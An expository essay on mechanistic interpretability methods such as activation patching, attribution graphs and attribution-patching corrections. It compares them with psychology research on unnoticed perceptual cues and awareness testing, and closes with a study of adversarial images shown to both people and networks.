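In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and lets the later layers recompute. If the output changes, the replaced activations carry some of the influence. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention and use it to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

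Their example is a network that adds three numbers, each from 0 to 9. The proposed algorithm first computes $x + y$, which the network would store at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on $(1, 2, 3)$. The output is 6.
2. Run it on $(4, 5, 6)$ and record the activations at $L$, which should encode 9.
3. Run it on $(1, 2, 3)$ again, but put the recorded activations at $L$.
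4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, $9 + 3 = 12$.

If the prediction is right for all million ordered pairs of inputs, then $L$ holds $x + y$ and the network uses it. The activations at $L$ might also be correlated with $z$, so that a probe could decode $z$ from them. But the second input had a different $z$, so an output of 12 shows that $z$ doesn't affect the output through $L$.

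If the location that stores $z$ passes the same kind of test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of neurons, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing those neurons.

The swap also rules out the unit that gave a misleading probe result earlier. In that network, $h_1 = i + j$ had no effect on the output, and $h_2 = i + j + k$ determined it. With the same two inputs, swapping $h_1$ leaves the output at 6 and swapping $h_2$ changes it to 15. Neither output is 12, so neither unit plays the role of $i + j$ in the algorithm.

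Geiger and colleagues used both probes and interventions on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 88.5% accuracy on a difficult test set. They looked for where the model represents the relation between the grammatical objects of the two sentences. Probes could decode this relation at nearly every location tested, but interventions found only a few where it affected the answer. Testing every location would have been intractable, so the researchers tried only those above the relevant words and a few special tokens, and they would have missed an influence stored elsewhere.

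### Accounting for the whole effect

An interchange intervention tests one proposed location. To find out whether anything is missing, researchers can compare the effect of the components they have named with the effect of changing the whole input. Let $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ be the outputs for two inputs, and let $F(x;\, C \leftarrow x')$ be the output for $x$ when the named components $C$ take the activations they have for $x'$. Then

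$$F(x') - F(x) = \big[F(x;\, C \leftarrow x') - F(x)\big] + \text{remainder}$$

If changing one word lowers the score for an answer by 5, and swapping the named components lowers it by only 3, the remaining drop of 2 shows that some of the word's influence is still unexplained, though it doesn't identify the missing components.

The remainder is easy to interpret only if the components' effects are additive. Suppose the output is $\max(a, b)$ for two internal units, which are both 1 for $x$ and both 0 for $x'$. If $C$ contains only $a$, changing $a$ to 0 on $x$ has no effect, and the whole change in output remains unexplained. But if we start from $x'$ and restore $a$ to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, so $a$ seems to explain the whole change and we miss $b$.

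Researchers call the first direction noising and the second denoising. The results reverse for $\min(a, b)$, which needs both units. Noising either unit removes the whole output, and denoising either one alone restores none of it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats these cases as OR and AND gates, with simple addition as a third case, and combines noising and denoising to distinguish them.

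Another test is to remove the same components from the network and from the proposed circuit, meaning the set of components that supposedly performs the task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a definition by Wang and colleagues. If $M$ is the full network and $K$ is a group of components in the circuit $C$, the incompleteness score is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

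In the $\max$ example, a circuit containing only $a$ gives the right output. If we remove $a$ from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, so the score of 1 shows that the circuit is missing the backup. However, the number of possible groups $K$ doubles with each component added to the circuit.

Neither test helps if the original comparison shows no effect. For XNOR, changing both inputs from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1, so there is no change to explain.

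### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) built this kind of accounting into graphs of how a language model arrives at its next word. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

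When the features completely replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because they included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the features leave out a lot that the model uses.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, so that the final output exactly matches the original model's. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges because they affect later features, but no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them.

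The input to a feature $t$, before its activation threshold, is then a sum over everything that feeds into it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. If features and tokens contribute 7 to a total of 10 and error nodes contribute 3, then 30% of that feature's input is unexplained. The graph's completeness score is the average explained share across its nodes, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. This score measures how much of the computation runs through features that a person can inspect, so it differs from the completeness that attribution scores satisfy.

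A full graph can have millions of edges, so readers usually see a pruned version, which shows even less of the computation. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

A graph can match the model's output exactly and still misdescribe how the model produced it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and found that the results generally agreed with the graph's predictions, with some deviations. *circuit-tracer*, a software library based on this work, computes similar graphs for any model with a trained transcoder and lets users run the same kind of check.

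### What frozen attention hides

Each attention head gives token $i$ a weight $p_i$ and outputs $\sum_i p_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the information taken from that token. Ameisen and colleagues hold the weights fixed at their values for the prompt, which keeps the effects in their attribution graph linear. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why the head attended to those tokens.

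Suppose a head attends to two tokens with $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 0$, and another word in the prompt raises the weight on the first token from 0.1 to 0.9. This raises the head's output by 0.8. But the graph treats the 0.9 as a constant and attributes the whole output to the first token. The attributions sum exactly to the output, so no error node shows the omission. A graph could therefore have a perfect completeness score and still omit a word that determined which token the head mostly attended to.

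The attribution graph may have missed an influence in one of Ameisen and colleagues' main examples. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". The prompt already contains the N, so the model has to determine that "National" is already abbreviated. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns. A direct test would be to replace "National" and compare the model's output when it recomputes its attention patterns with its output when they are held fixed.

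### Components that compensate

Removing a component can have little effect because other components compensate for the loss. Suppose the output is the sum of a unit $a$ and a later backup unit, $\max(0, 1 - a)$. At $a = 1$ the backup is 0 and the output is 1. Setting $a$ to 0 raises the backup to 1, so the output doesn't change. If we also hold the backup at 0, the output falls to 0. The direct effect of removing $a$ is −1 and the indirect effect through the backup is +1. Activation patching measures only their total, which is 0.

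McGrath and colleagues described this kind of self-repair in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. Kramár and colleagues, who cite that work, accept that the effect could make activation patching miss components, and that their own evaluation wouldn't count those misses because it uses activation patching as the ground truth.

In Pythia-12B, an open language model, Kramár and colleagues found two neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, the rest of the network cancelled about 81% and 92% of these neurons' direct effects. These were extreme cases, which the team examined because a faster method had missed them. Among all neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so the network doesn't cancel most neurons' direct effects to anything like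 this extent.

Measuring direct effects is quick and avoids the problem of compensation, but it misses every component that affects the output only through other components. Components at earlier tokens have no direct effect on the next word, because the model computes its prediction from the activations at the last token.

### Saturation and cancellation in attribution patching

Swapping billions of activations one at a time would take billions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass. If a component's activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is

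$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla F(a)$$

This estimate also relies on the gradient, so it can miss the same saturated influences. When only one attention score changes, its attention weight follows a logistic curve. If the score falls from 6 to 0, the weight falls from about 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated fall is about 0.015, which is about 34 times too small.

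Gradient-based attribution can also miss a neuron whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by about 11%, the two estimates cancel and the neuron scores 0.

Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, AtP\*, makes two changes. For the activations that determine attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra runs. To handle cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the network in the example has 10 layers and the indirect effect passes through just one later layer, blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10, while blocking any other layer gives 0. After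 a small adjustment for the neuron's own layer, the average is $10/9$, so the neuron no longer scores zero.

The AtP\* paper tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other methods tested, and AtP\* usually did better still. In the two cleanest tests on Pythia-12B, AtP\* missed only a small minority of the important components. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the attention weights. Blocking gradients through layers mattered less when the results were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

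The AtP\* paper also estimates how large an effect the method could have missed. In one test, the researchers set aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest, then patched random groups of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of groups that included it with that of groups that didn't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. This check assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so it is probably least reliable for backup components and other redundant ones.

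### Corrections since AtP\*

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature gave worse estimates than no correction.

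They instead add a second term for the whole network:

$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In the attention example, this raises the estimated fall from 0.015 to only 0.06, when the true fall is 0.50. Splitting the change into five equal steps and correcting each one gives 0.49.

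The table shows some of their results. Each figure is the average error for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task the model has to choose which of two people a sentence refers to, and in the fact task it has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
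| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but barely helps with facts, where the uncorrected estimates were worst. A single correction can also overshoot badly, as it did for Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of the comparison because it scores different components, so it isn't clear how much better their method is.

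One attention head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect in the name task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the original estimate. A high score means the estimate may be unreliable. This head scored 1.32, well above their cut-off of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, the cut-off caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

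Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes Guided-AP, in which a researcher patches a small sample of components and adds the median error of their estimates to every estimate that remains unchecked. The researcher uses the remaining compute to measure the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of compute only to measure the components with the largest estimates.

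That improvement is less useful for finding misses, because a component with a large effect but an estimate near zero is unlikely to be measured and gets the same small adjustment as everything else. A second version of Guided-AP is more promising because it learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and components that were badly misjudged on one set of prompts tended to be misjudged on another. Correcting for these recurring errors reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% when the models completed facts.

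### Concept circuits in vision transformers

The methods so far explain a single prompt or the difference between two inputs. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for spurious correlations in an image classifier as a whole, without labels marking which images contain them. They train a cross-layer transcoder on a vision transformer and treat its features as concepts, such as "wheels" or "grid". The transcoder's weights show how strongly each concept $s$ feeds into a later concept $t$.

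Two concepts can have a strong connection and never appear together, in which case the connection has no effect in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the connection by the probability that both concepts are active:

$$\hat w_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

The result is a concept circuit for the whole model. To audit a class, the method finds the concept that most affects the class's score and identifies which earlier concepts feed into it. It then counts how often each earlier concept appears with that concept in images of the class from three datasets. The method treats a strongly connected concept as a suspected spurious correlation if it rarely appears in these images and as causal if it appears often.

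In the two example classes, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had identified as spurious features. This agreement is encouraging, but two examples aren't enough to estimate how many spurious correlations the method misses or how many of its flags are false alarms.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of whether the circuits reflect what the models use. For 50 random classes, they replaced the activations of 10 concepts with their averages and measured accuracy. They chose the concepts at random, by the combined weight $\hat w$, or by one of its two components alone.

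| Concepts removed | Accuracy of CLIP | Accuracy of DINO | Accuracy of supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Chosen at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Highest co-occurrence | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Strongest connection | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Highest combined weight | 22% | 62% | 44% |

Removing the concepts with the highest combined weight did the most damage in every model, so the circuits identify influential concepts. But the method flags different concepts as spurious, and these rarely appear with the class. A strong connection is most likely to be meaningless when the concept and class rarely appear together, so the flagged concepts need their own test.

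Chen and colleagues also tried to stop a CLIP classifier from relying on the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds, a known spurious correlation. They switched off the concepts that appeared in the circuit for only one type of background. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for the best earlier method they tested, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. They don't report results for birds photographed on water. More importantly, they had to sort the training images by background first, so the experiment doesn't test whether the circuits can reveal a spurious correlation that isn't already known.

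The method could also misclassify a spurious signal as legitimate. If every available X-ray of young children carried the same hospital tag, the tag would be strongly connected to the class and constantly appear with it, so the method would label it "causal". Using several datasets makes this less likely only if some of them lack the signal. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their transcoders capture attention only indirectly, and that a person still has to look at the images that activate a concept to recognise it as graffiti.

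## Background cues in human perception

What people see depends partly on cues they don't notice or can't describe. Psychologists have tested this in several ways since the 1940s and found strong evidence that such cues shape perception. It is much harder to show that people are completely unaware of the cues, and some of the best-known evidence that they are comes from tests that were probably too weak to detect awareness.

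### Attending from clues to an object

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that all perception relies on clues the perceiver isn't attending to. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of recognising a face. A person attends to the whole face while relying on the nose, the eyes and the distances between them. Polanyi calls awareness of the face focal and awareness of the features subsidiary. The person attends *from* the features *to* the face, and usually can't say which features made it recognisable.

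Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, illustrates the idea with a finger seen through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. As the finger moves towards the eye, it seems to swell. Without the paper it seems to stay the same size, although its image in the eye grows just as much. Polanyi argues that the paper hides the surroundings, which normally help keep the finger's apparent size constant even though nobody is looking at them. But the pinhole also limits the view to one eye and keeps the finger sharp at any distance, which removes other clues to how far away it is, so the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings.

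Polanyi divides the clues into subliminal and marginal ones. People can't directly experience subliminal clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles or the stirring of the balance organ in the inner ear. Marginal clues, such as the objects hidden by the paper, are visible to anyone who looks at them directly. To show that subliminal clues can guide behaviour, Polanyi cites an experiment by Hefferline and his collaborators, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical activity a million times.

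Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. Polanyi describes a skier who is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but can't state the principles by which he keeps his balance. So people may be fully aware of a cue and still be unable to explain what it does for them.

Asking people about a cue can also change how it works. Polanyi points out that if someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of their lips, the meaning fades. He concludes that nobody can rely on a thing as a clue while attending to it only for its own sake, though he admits that the meaning is hardly ever lost completely. If he is right, an experimenter who tells people to watch for a background cue may stop it from working as a background cue.

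Knowing about a cue doesn't always remove its influence. In a skewed room built by Ames, a boy in one corner looks taller than a man in another, and the illusion usually persists after the viewer learns the trick. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had explained such illusions as unconscious reasoning from the premise that rooms are rectangular. Polanyi objects that a viewer could just as well reason from the premise that boys are shorter than men, which would dispel the illusion, so the inference doesn't explain why the viewer sees the boy as taller. He attributes the illusion to the combined influence of all the ordinary rooms the viewer has seen, most of which the viewer can't remember. Tapping the walls with a stick can eventually provide enough contrary clues for the viewer to see the room as skewed.

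### The shock experiment and Eriksen's objection

Polanyi's main experimental evidence came from Lazarus and McCleary, who published their results in 1949 and 1951. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but misidentified the syllables when asked. Lazarus and McCleary called this subception.

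A person who misidentifies a syllable may still have seen something useful. Suppose that only two syllables contain an X and that both come with a shock. A person who glimpses the X might name the wrong one of the two and still have good reason to expect a shock. The person's body can show a graded response to this partial information, whereas a spoken answer is either right or wrong.

The psychologist Charles Eriksen challenged the findings in 1956. The dispute was less settled than Polanyi suggests. Polanyi says it ended in 1960, when Eriksen confirmed the experiments and accepted them as evidence of subception, but Eriksen's 1960 survey is better known for concluding that there was no convincing evidence that people respond to stimuli too weak for them to report.

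In an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe that Polanyi mentions, some participants worked out how to avoid shocks and did so deliberately. They behaved differently from those who avoided shocks without being able to say how. This difference in behaviour is more informative than a failure to answer a question, since people can fail to answer for many reasons. But participants could readily observe what predicted the shocks once someone had pointed it out, so in Polanyi's terms these clues were closer to marginal than subliminal.

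### Cues that merge

People can also lose access to a cue because the visual system has combined it with another. One cue to how steeply a surface slants is binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. Another is texture, since floor tiles look smaller and more tightly packed the further away they are. If the two cues give estimates $s_D$ and $s_T$ with independent random errors, the most precise combination is a weighted average:

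$$\hat s = \frac{r_D\, s_D + r_T\, s_T}{r_D + r_T}$$

The weights $r_D$ and $r_T$ are the cues' reliabilities, each equal to 1 divided by the variance of that cue's error. If each cue alone has a typical error of 4 degrees, they get equal weight, and the average has a typical error of $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ degrees. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) tested this model by measuring how reliable each cue was by itself across a range of slants and viewing distances.

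Averaging can also hide differences. If disparity indicates 5 degrees more slant and texture 5 degrees less, the equally weighted average stays the same. Someone with access only to the average couldn't tell this surface from one on which the cues agree, even if they could detect either change when the other cue was absent.

Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining sensory information*, tested whether people lose the separate estimates when they combine cues. They asked observers to pick the odd stimulus out of a set on any basis, so observers could use the separate disparity or texture estimates if they still had them. The observers lost access to the single cues when both were visual, but not when one came from sight and the other from touch. This seems sensible, because two visual cues from the same place nearly always belong to the same surface, whereas a person may be touching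 one object while looking at another.

*Fusion of visual cues is not mandatory in children* (Nardini, Bedford and Mareschal, 2010) compared 20 adults with 20 six-year-olds. Participants judged whether two discs had the same slant. One disc was slanted at 45 degrees, and on some trials the other differed from it in disparity, texture or both.

- When both cues changed in the same direction, adults did better than with either cue alone. The children did about as well as with their better single cue.
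- When the cues changed in opposite directions, adults did worse than with either cue alone. The children's performance fell between their results for the two single cues.

Adding a second cue therefore made adults worse at seeing a difference they could see with one. The children, who hadn't merged the cues, could still use them separately. In another experiment, participants didn't get the full benefit of combining the two cues until age 12. Nardini and colleagues suggest that keeping the cues separate helps children notice when the cues conflict and recalibrate them.

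The claim that six-year-olds outperformed adults on conflicting cues needs some qualification. The discs differed by 25 degrees for the children and only 12.5 degrees for the adults, to make the single-cue tasks equally hard. The children did better relative to their own ability with single cues, and there is no reason to think they would have detected the smaller conflicts shown to the adults.

"Mandatory" fusion is also slightly too strong a term for adults. They did marginally better on conflicting cues than complete fusion would predict ($p = 0.056$), and Hillis and colleagues had found some remaining access to single cues. Still, this is some of the best evidence that people can lose access to a cue that affects what they see, because the participants were trying to find a difference and the conclusion depends on a clear drop in performance rather than a failure to find any awareness.

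### Teaching adults a new cue

Psychologists can also create a background cue by training people to use one. In 2006, Haijiang, Saunders, Stone and Backus did this with a rotating wire-frame cube, which can appear to turn in either of two directions. On some trials, they added depth cues that made the direction clear, and the direction depended on the cube's location. They mixed these with trials in which the cube was ambiguous. After training, people tended to see the ambiguous cube turn in the direction that had been paired with its location.

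This is a form of classical conditioning known as cue recruitment, in which the trusted depth cues correspond to the food in Pavlov's experiments and location to the bell. *Disambiguation of Necker cube rotation by monocular and binocular depth cues* (Harrison, Backus and Jain, 2011) reports that the learned bias resisted training in the opposite direction the next day.

Anyone could see where the cube was, so participants might have noticed the rule and used it deliberately. Di Luca, Ernst and Backus (2010), in *Learning to Use an Invisible Visual Signal for Perception*, avoided this problem with a signal that people couldn't see. They stretched one eye's image vertically by 2%, so a line 7.5 degrees above the centre moved by only 0.15 degrees. The visual system registers this difference between the eyes, but other depth cues masked any effect on how things looked. In several control experiments,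 Di Luca and colleagues checked that participants couldn't see which eye had the stretched image.

Twenty people watched a horizontal cylinder that seemed to rotate with its front side moving either up or down. On training trials, dots with binocular disparity and a rectangle that hid part of the cylinder's far side made the direction clear. Stretching the right eye's image was paired with upward rotation for half the participants and with downward rotation for the other half. After 20 longer training trials, each participant saw 80 blocks, each with four training trials and one probe trial in which the cylinder's direction of rotation was ambiguous.

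The proportion of probe trials on which participants saw the trained direction rose gradually and levelled off at about 67%, compared with the 50% expected if the stretched image had no effect. The fitted learning curve had a time constant of 76 training trials, so about 63% of the eventual gain came within the first 76 trials. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 participants individually and was still present in a final set of 40 probe trials without further training.

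If the participants couldn't see the signal, a deliberate strategy can't explain this result. That makes the experiment stronger evidence for learning without awareness than the one with cubes, provided the control experiments were sensitive enough to detect anyone who could see the signal. The signal biased perception but didn't determine it, since participants saw the trained direction on only 67% of the probe trials.

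The visual system doesn't recruit every predictive signal as a cue. *Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals* (2010) found no effect from sounds, spots or swirling dots that didn't belong to the rotating object. A follow-up, *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli* (2014), found weak learning for a visual signal outside the object, but still none for sound. It also notes that location and direction of movement usually produce stronger learning than an object's shape or vertical disparity, the kind of signal that Di Luca and colleagues used. So a person's failure to learn one cue in these experiments is weak evidence about whether they would learn another.

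### Learned layouts

Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang introduced another much-studied example in 1998. In their task, people look for a T among a number of Ls and report which way the T is pointing. Half of the displays are new each time. The others repeat throughout the experiment, with the T in the same place among the same Ls, but participants aren't told this. They get faster at both kinds of display, but their gain is usually about a tenth of a second larger for the repeated ones. Psychologists call this contextual cueing, because the arrangement of the Ls becomes a cue to the position of the T.

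The speed-up is very reliable, and nobody seriously disputes that the layout causes it. However, *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) cites evidence that most of the gain comes from a small number of the repeated displays, and that people learn the positions of only the two or three Ls closest to the target.

To find out whether people are aware of the repetition, researchers usually end the experiment with a recognition test. They mix the repeated displays with new ones and ask participants which ones they have seen before. In another version, they replace the T with an L and ask participants to guess where the T would have been. If the group's score isn't significantly better than chance, researchers typically conclude that the learning was unconscious.

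### Awareness tests that are too weak

When a test finds no significant awareness, people may have learned unconsciously, or the test may have been too small to detect what they knew. Vadillo and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of contextual cueing, containing 181 statistical tests of awareness, and their results suggest that the second explanation fits better. About 78.5% of the tests found no significant awareness, but 21.5% did, and chance alone would have produced at most about 5% if nobody had been aware of anything. Awareness scores were also above chance in about two thirds of the experiments, rather than the half expected without awareness.

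Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size for 96 of the tests, defined as the average difference from chance divided by how much that difference varies between people. The combined estimate was 0.31. With 16 participants, the median in these studies, a test would detect an effect of that size only about 21% of the time, almost exactly the proportion of tests that did detect one. A study would need 84 participants to detect it 80% of the time. Even after Vadillo and colleagues removed every individually significant test, the combined effect was 0.16, clearly above zero.

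Tests with more trials found awareness more often, and studies with larger samples also tended to find it more often, though this trend was weaker. In one experiment by Smyth and Shanks, a test with 96 trials found significant awareness, but one with 24 trials did not. This pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that journals preferred to publish significant results. If they had, small, noisy studies should have produced more of the significant results, because their results are more likely to fall far from chance.

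Vadillo and colleagues argue that such weak recognition could still account for the large, reliable gain in speed, because the speed measure is much more precise than the awareness test. The speed measure usually averages over more than 500 trials, while the awareness test seldom has more than 40. Suppose someone has learned two of 12 repeated displays and guesses about everything else. On average, they will correctly recognise seven of the repeated displays and wrongly "recognise" six of 12 new ones. An awareness test could easily miss this difference of one display, even if the two learned displays produced the whole gain in speed.

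### Selecting the unaware participants

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. These people still search the repeated displays faster, which looks like proof of unconscious learning. Vadillo and colleagues show why it isn't, using a simple model in which a single memory of strength $s$ produces both measures:

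$$\text{gain in milliseconds} = 100s + 30e_1, \qquad \text{awareness score} = 0.3s + e_2$$

Here $s$ varies between people with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent random errors, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average gain is 100 milliseconds. About 39% of these simulated people score at or below zero for awareness, yet their average gain is about 70 milliseconds. Most of them have a memory of the displays but scored low because of random error in the awareness test.

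The model also explains why researchers often find no significant correlation between awareness and speed. Both measures depend on the same memory, but their true correlation in the model is only about 0.28, and a study would need about 100 participants to detect it 80% of the time. In one published study, researchers treated a correlation of 0.42 as no relationship because it wasn't significant. Vadillo and colleagues calculate that this result was compatible with any correlation from −0.14 to 0.77.

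### How far the criticism goes

Vadillo and colleagues conclude that learning in these experiments was conscious. Their evidence is convincing against the usual argument for unconscious learning, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. They acknowledge that researchers were less likely to report full statistics for non-significant tests, so 0.31 may be too high. A group can also score above chance when only a few people noticed the repetition. Even someone who picks out the repeated displays may be relying on a vague sense of familiarity, which isn't obviously the same as knowing that the displays repeat.

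Vadillo and colleagues' own Bayesian analysis leaves more room for doubt. It compares how well each result fits two hypotheses, no awareness and some awareness. Most of the tests favoured no awareness, but none did so strongly, whereas some strongly favoured awareness. They recommend that researchers keep collecting data until the evidence strongly favours either hypothesis.

Ben Colagiuri and Evan Livesey addressed part of this challenge in *Contextual cuing as a form of nonconscious learning* (2016), using much larger samples. They found no sign that people who recognized the displays better gained more speed from them. This is more convincing than a missing correlation among 16 people. However, a larger sample doesn't make each person's awareness score more reliable, and an unreliable score can hide a real relationship.

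*Unconscious or underpowered?* extends the criticism to probabilistic cuing, in which people learn to search first where a target usually appears. It argues that small samples and unreliable awareness measures make false negatives especially likely. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* notes that researchers have paid very little attention to whether their methods for inferring unconscious processes are adequate. These criticisms don't threaten the finding that layouts speed up search, but they do mean that a short quiz at the end of an experiment is poor evidence that people don't know about a cue.

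### Naming the wrong cause

People can be aware of a cue and still be wrong about whether it influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In the best-known one, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

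Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Shoppers expect quality, rather than position, to affect their choice, so they mention the knit or the feel of the fabric. A recognition test couldn't have revealed this mistake, because every shopper could see where the stockings were.

Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that the shoppers may have been asked about the wrong cause. If people inspect the stockings from left to right and tend to prefer the pair they examined last, position affects the choice only by determining the order of inspection. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be accurately reporting the impression that led to the choice, even though the order produced that impression. Having shoppers start at the right-hand end could test this. If the order of inspection is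 responsible, they should then prefer the pair on the far left.

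## How far networks and human perceivers are alike

People and networks can both respond to a cue that is later hard to recover. They sometimes do this through the same calculation, but in other cases only the outcome is similar.

The closest match is between merged cues in human vision and summed inputs in a network. An adult looking at a slanted surface combines disparity and texture into one estimate, much as a network that adds many bits passes on only their total. In both cases, anything that receives only the combined value can't detect changes that cancel out, so the mechanism is alike, at least at the level of the calculation. However, a transformer's attention can retrieve activations from earlier tokens, so a sum at one token doesn't erase its terms from the rest of the network. Adults comparing slanted discs seem to have little such access to the separate cues.

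Polanyi's marginal clues, which anyone can see by looking straight at them, resemble features such as background blur that a probe could decode but attribution doesn't score. Both are found once somebody checks for them, but they are missed for different reasons. A clue is marginal because the perceiver isn't attending to it, whereas blur goes unscored because the researcher didn't list it, even though the network may give it more weight than anything else in the picture.

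Researchers may reason the same way about weak awareness tests and weak probes, treating a failure to find something as evidence that it isn't there. But the tests usually fail for different reasons. Awareness tests often have too few trials, so more data helps, while a linear probe for XOR stays at chance however many examples it gets.

A closer parallel is that tests of both people and networks can target the wrong information. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that an awareness test must cover the information that improved people's performance. In the visual search experiments, people may learn only the few letters nearest the target, so testing whether they recognise whole displays could miss what they know. The early linear probes of OthelloGPT failed in a similar way, because they were trained to classify discs as black or white when the network encoded them as "mine" or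 "yours".

### Images altered to mislead networks

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared people and networks directly by showing them the same images, altered with adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to an image's pixels that make a network misclassify it, and they usually look like meaningless noise to a person.

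In the most informative experiment, 389 participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph with no time limit. The photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who just preferred the sharper image would pick the same version in both kinds of block, so that preference can't explain the results.

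When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, participants chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to create the perturbations chose it on 85.3% of trials. If the perturbation determines the answer on a share $q$ of trials and the rest are guesses, the expected rate is $0.5 + q/2$, so $q$ is about 4% for people and 71% for the network. The perturbations therefore shifted both sets of choices in the same direction, but had a much smaller effect on people. The human effect was reliable and grew with larger perturbations.

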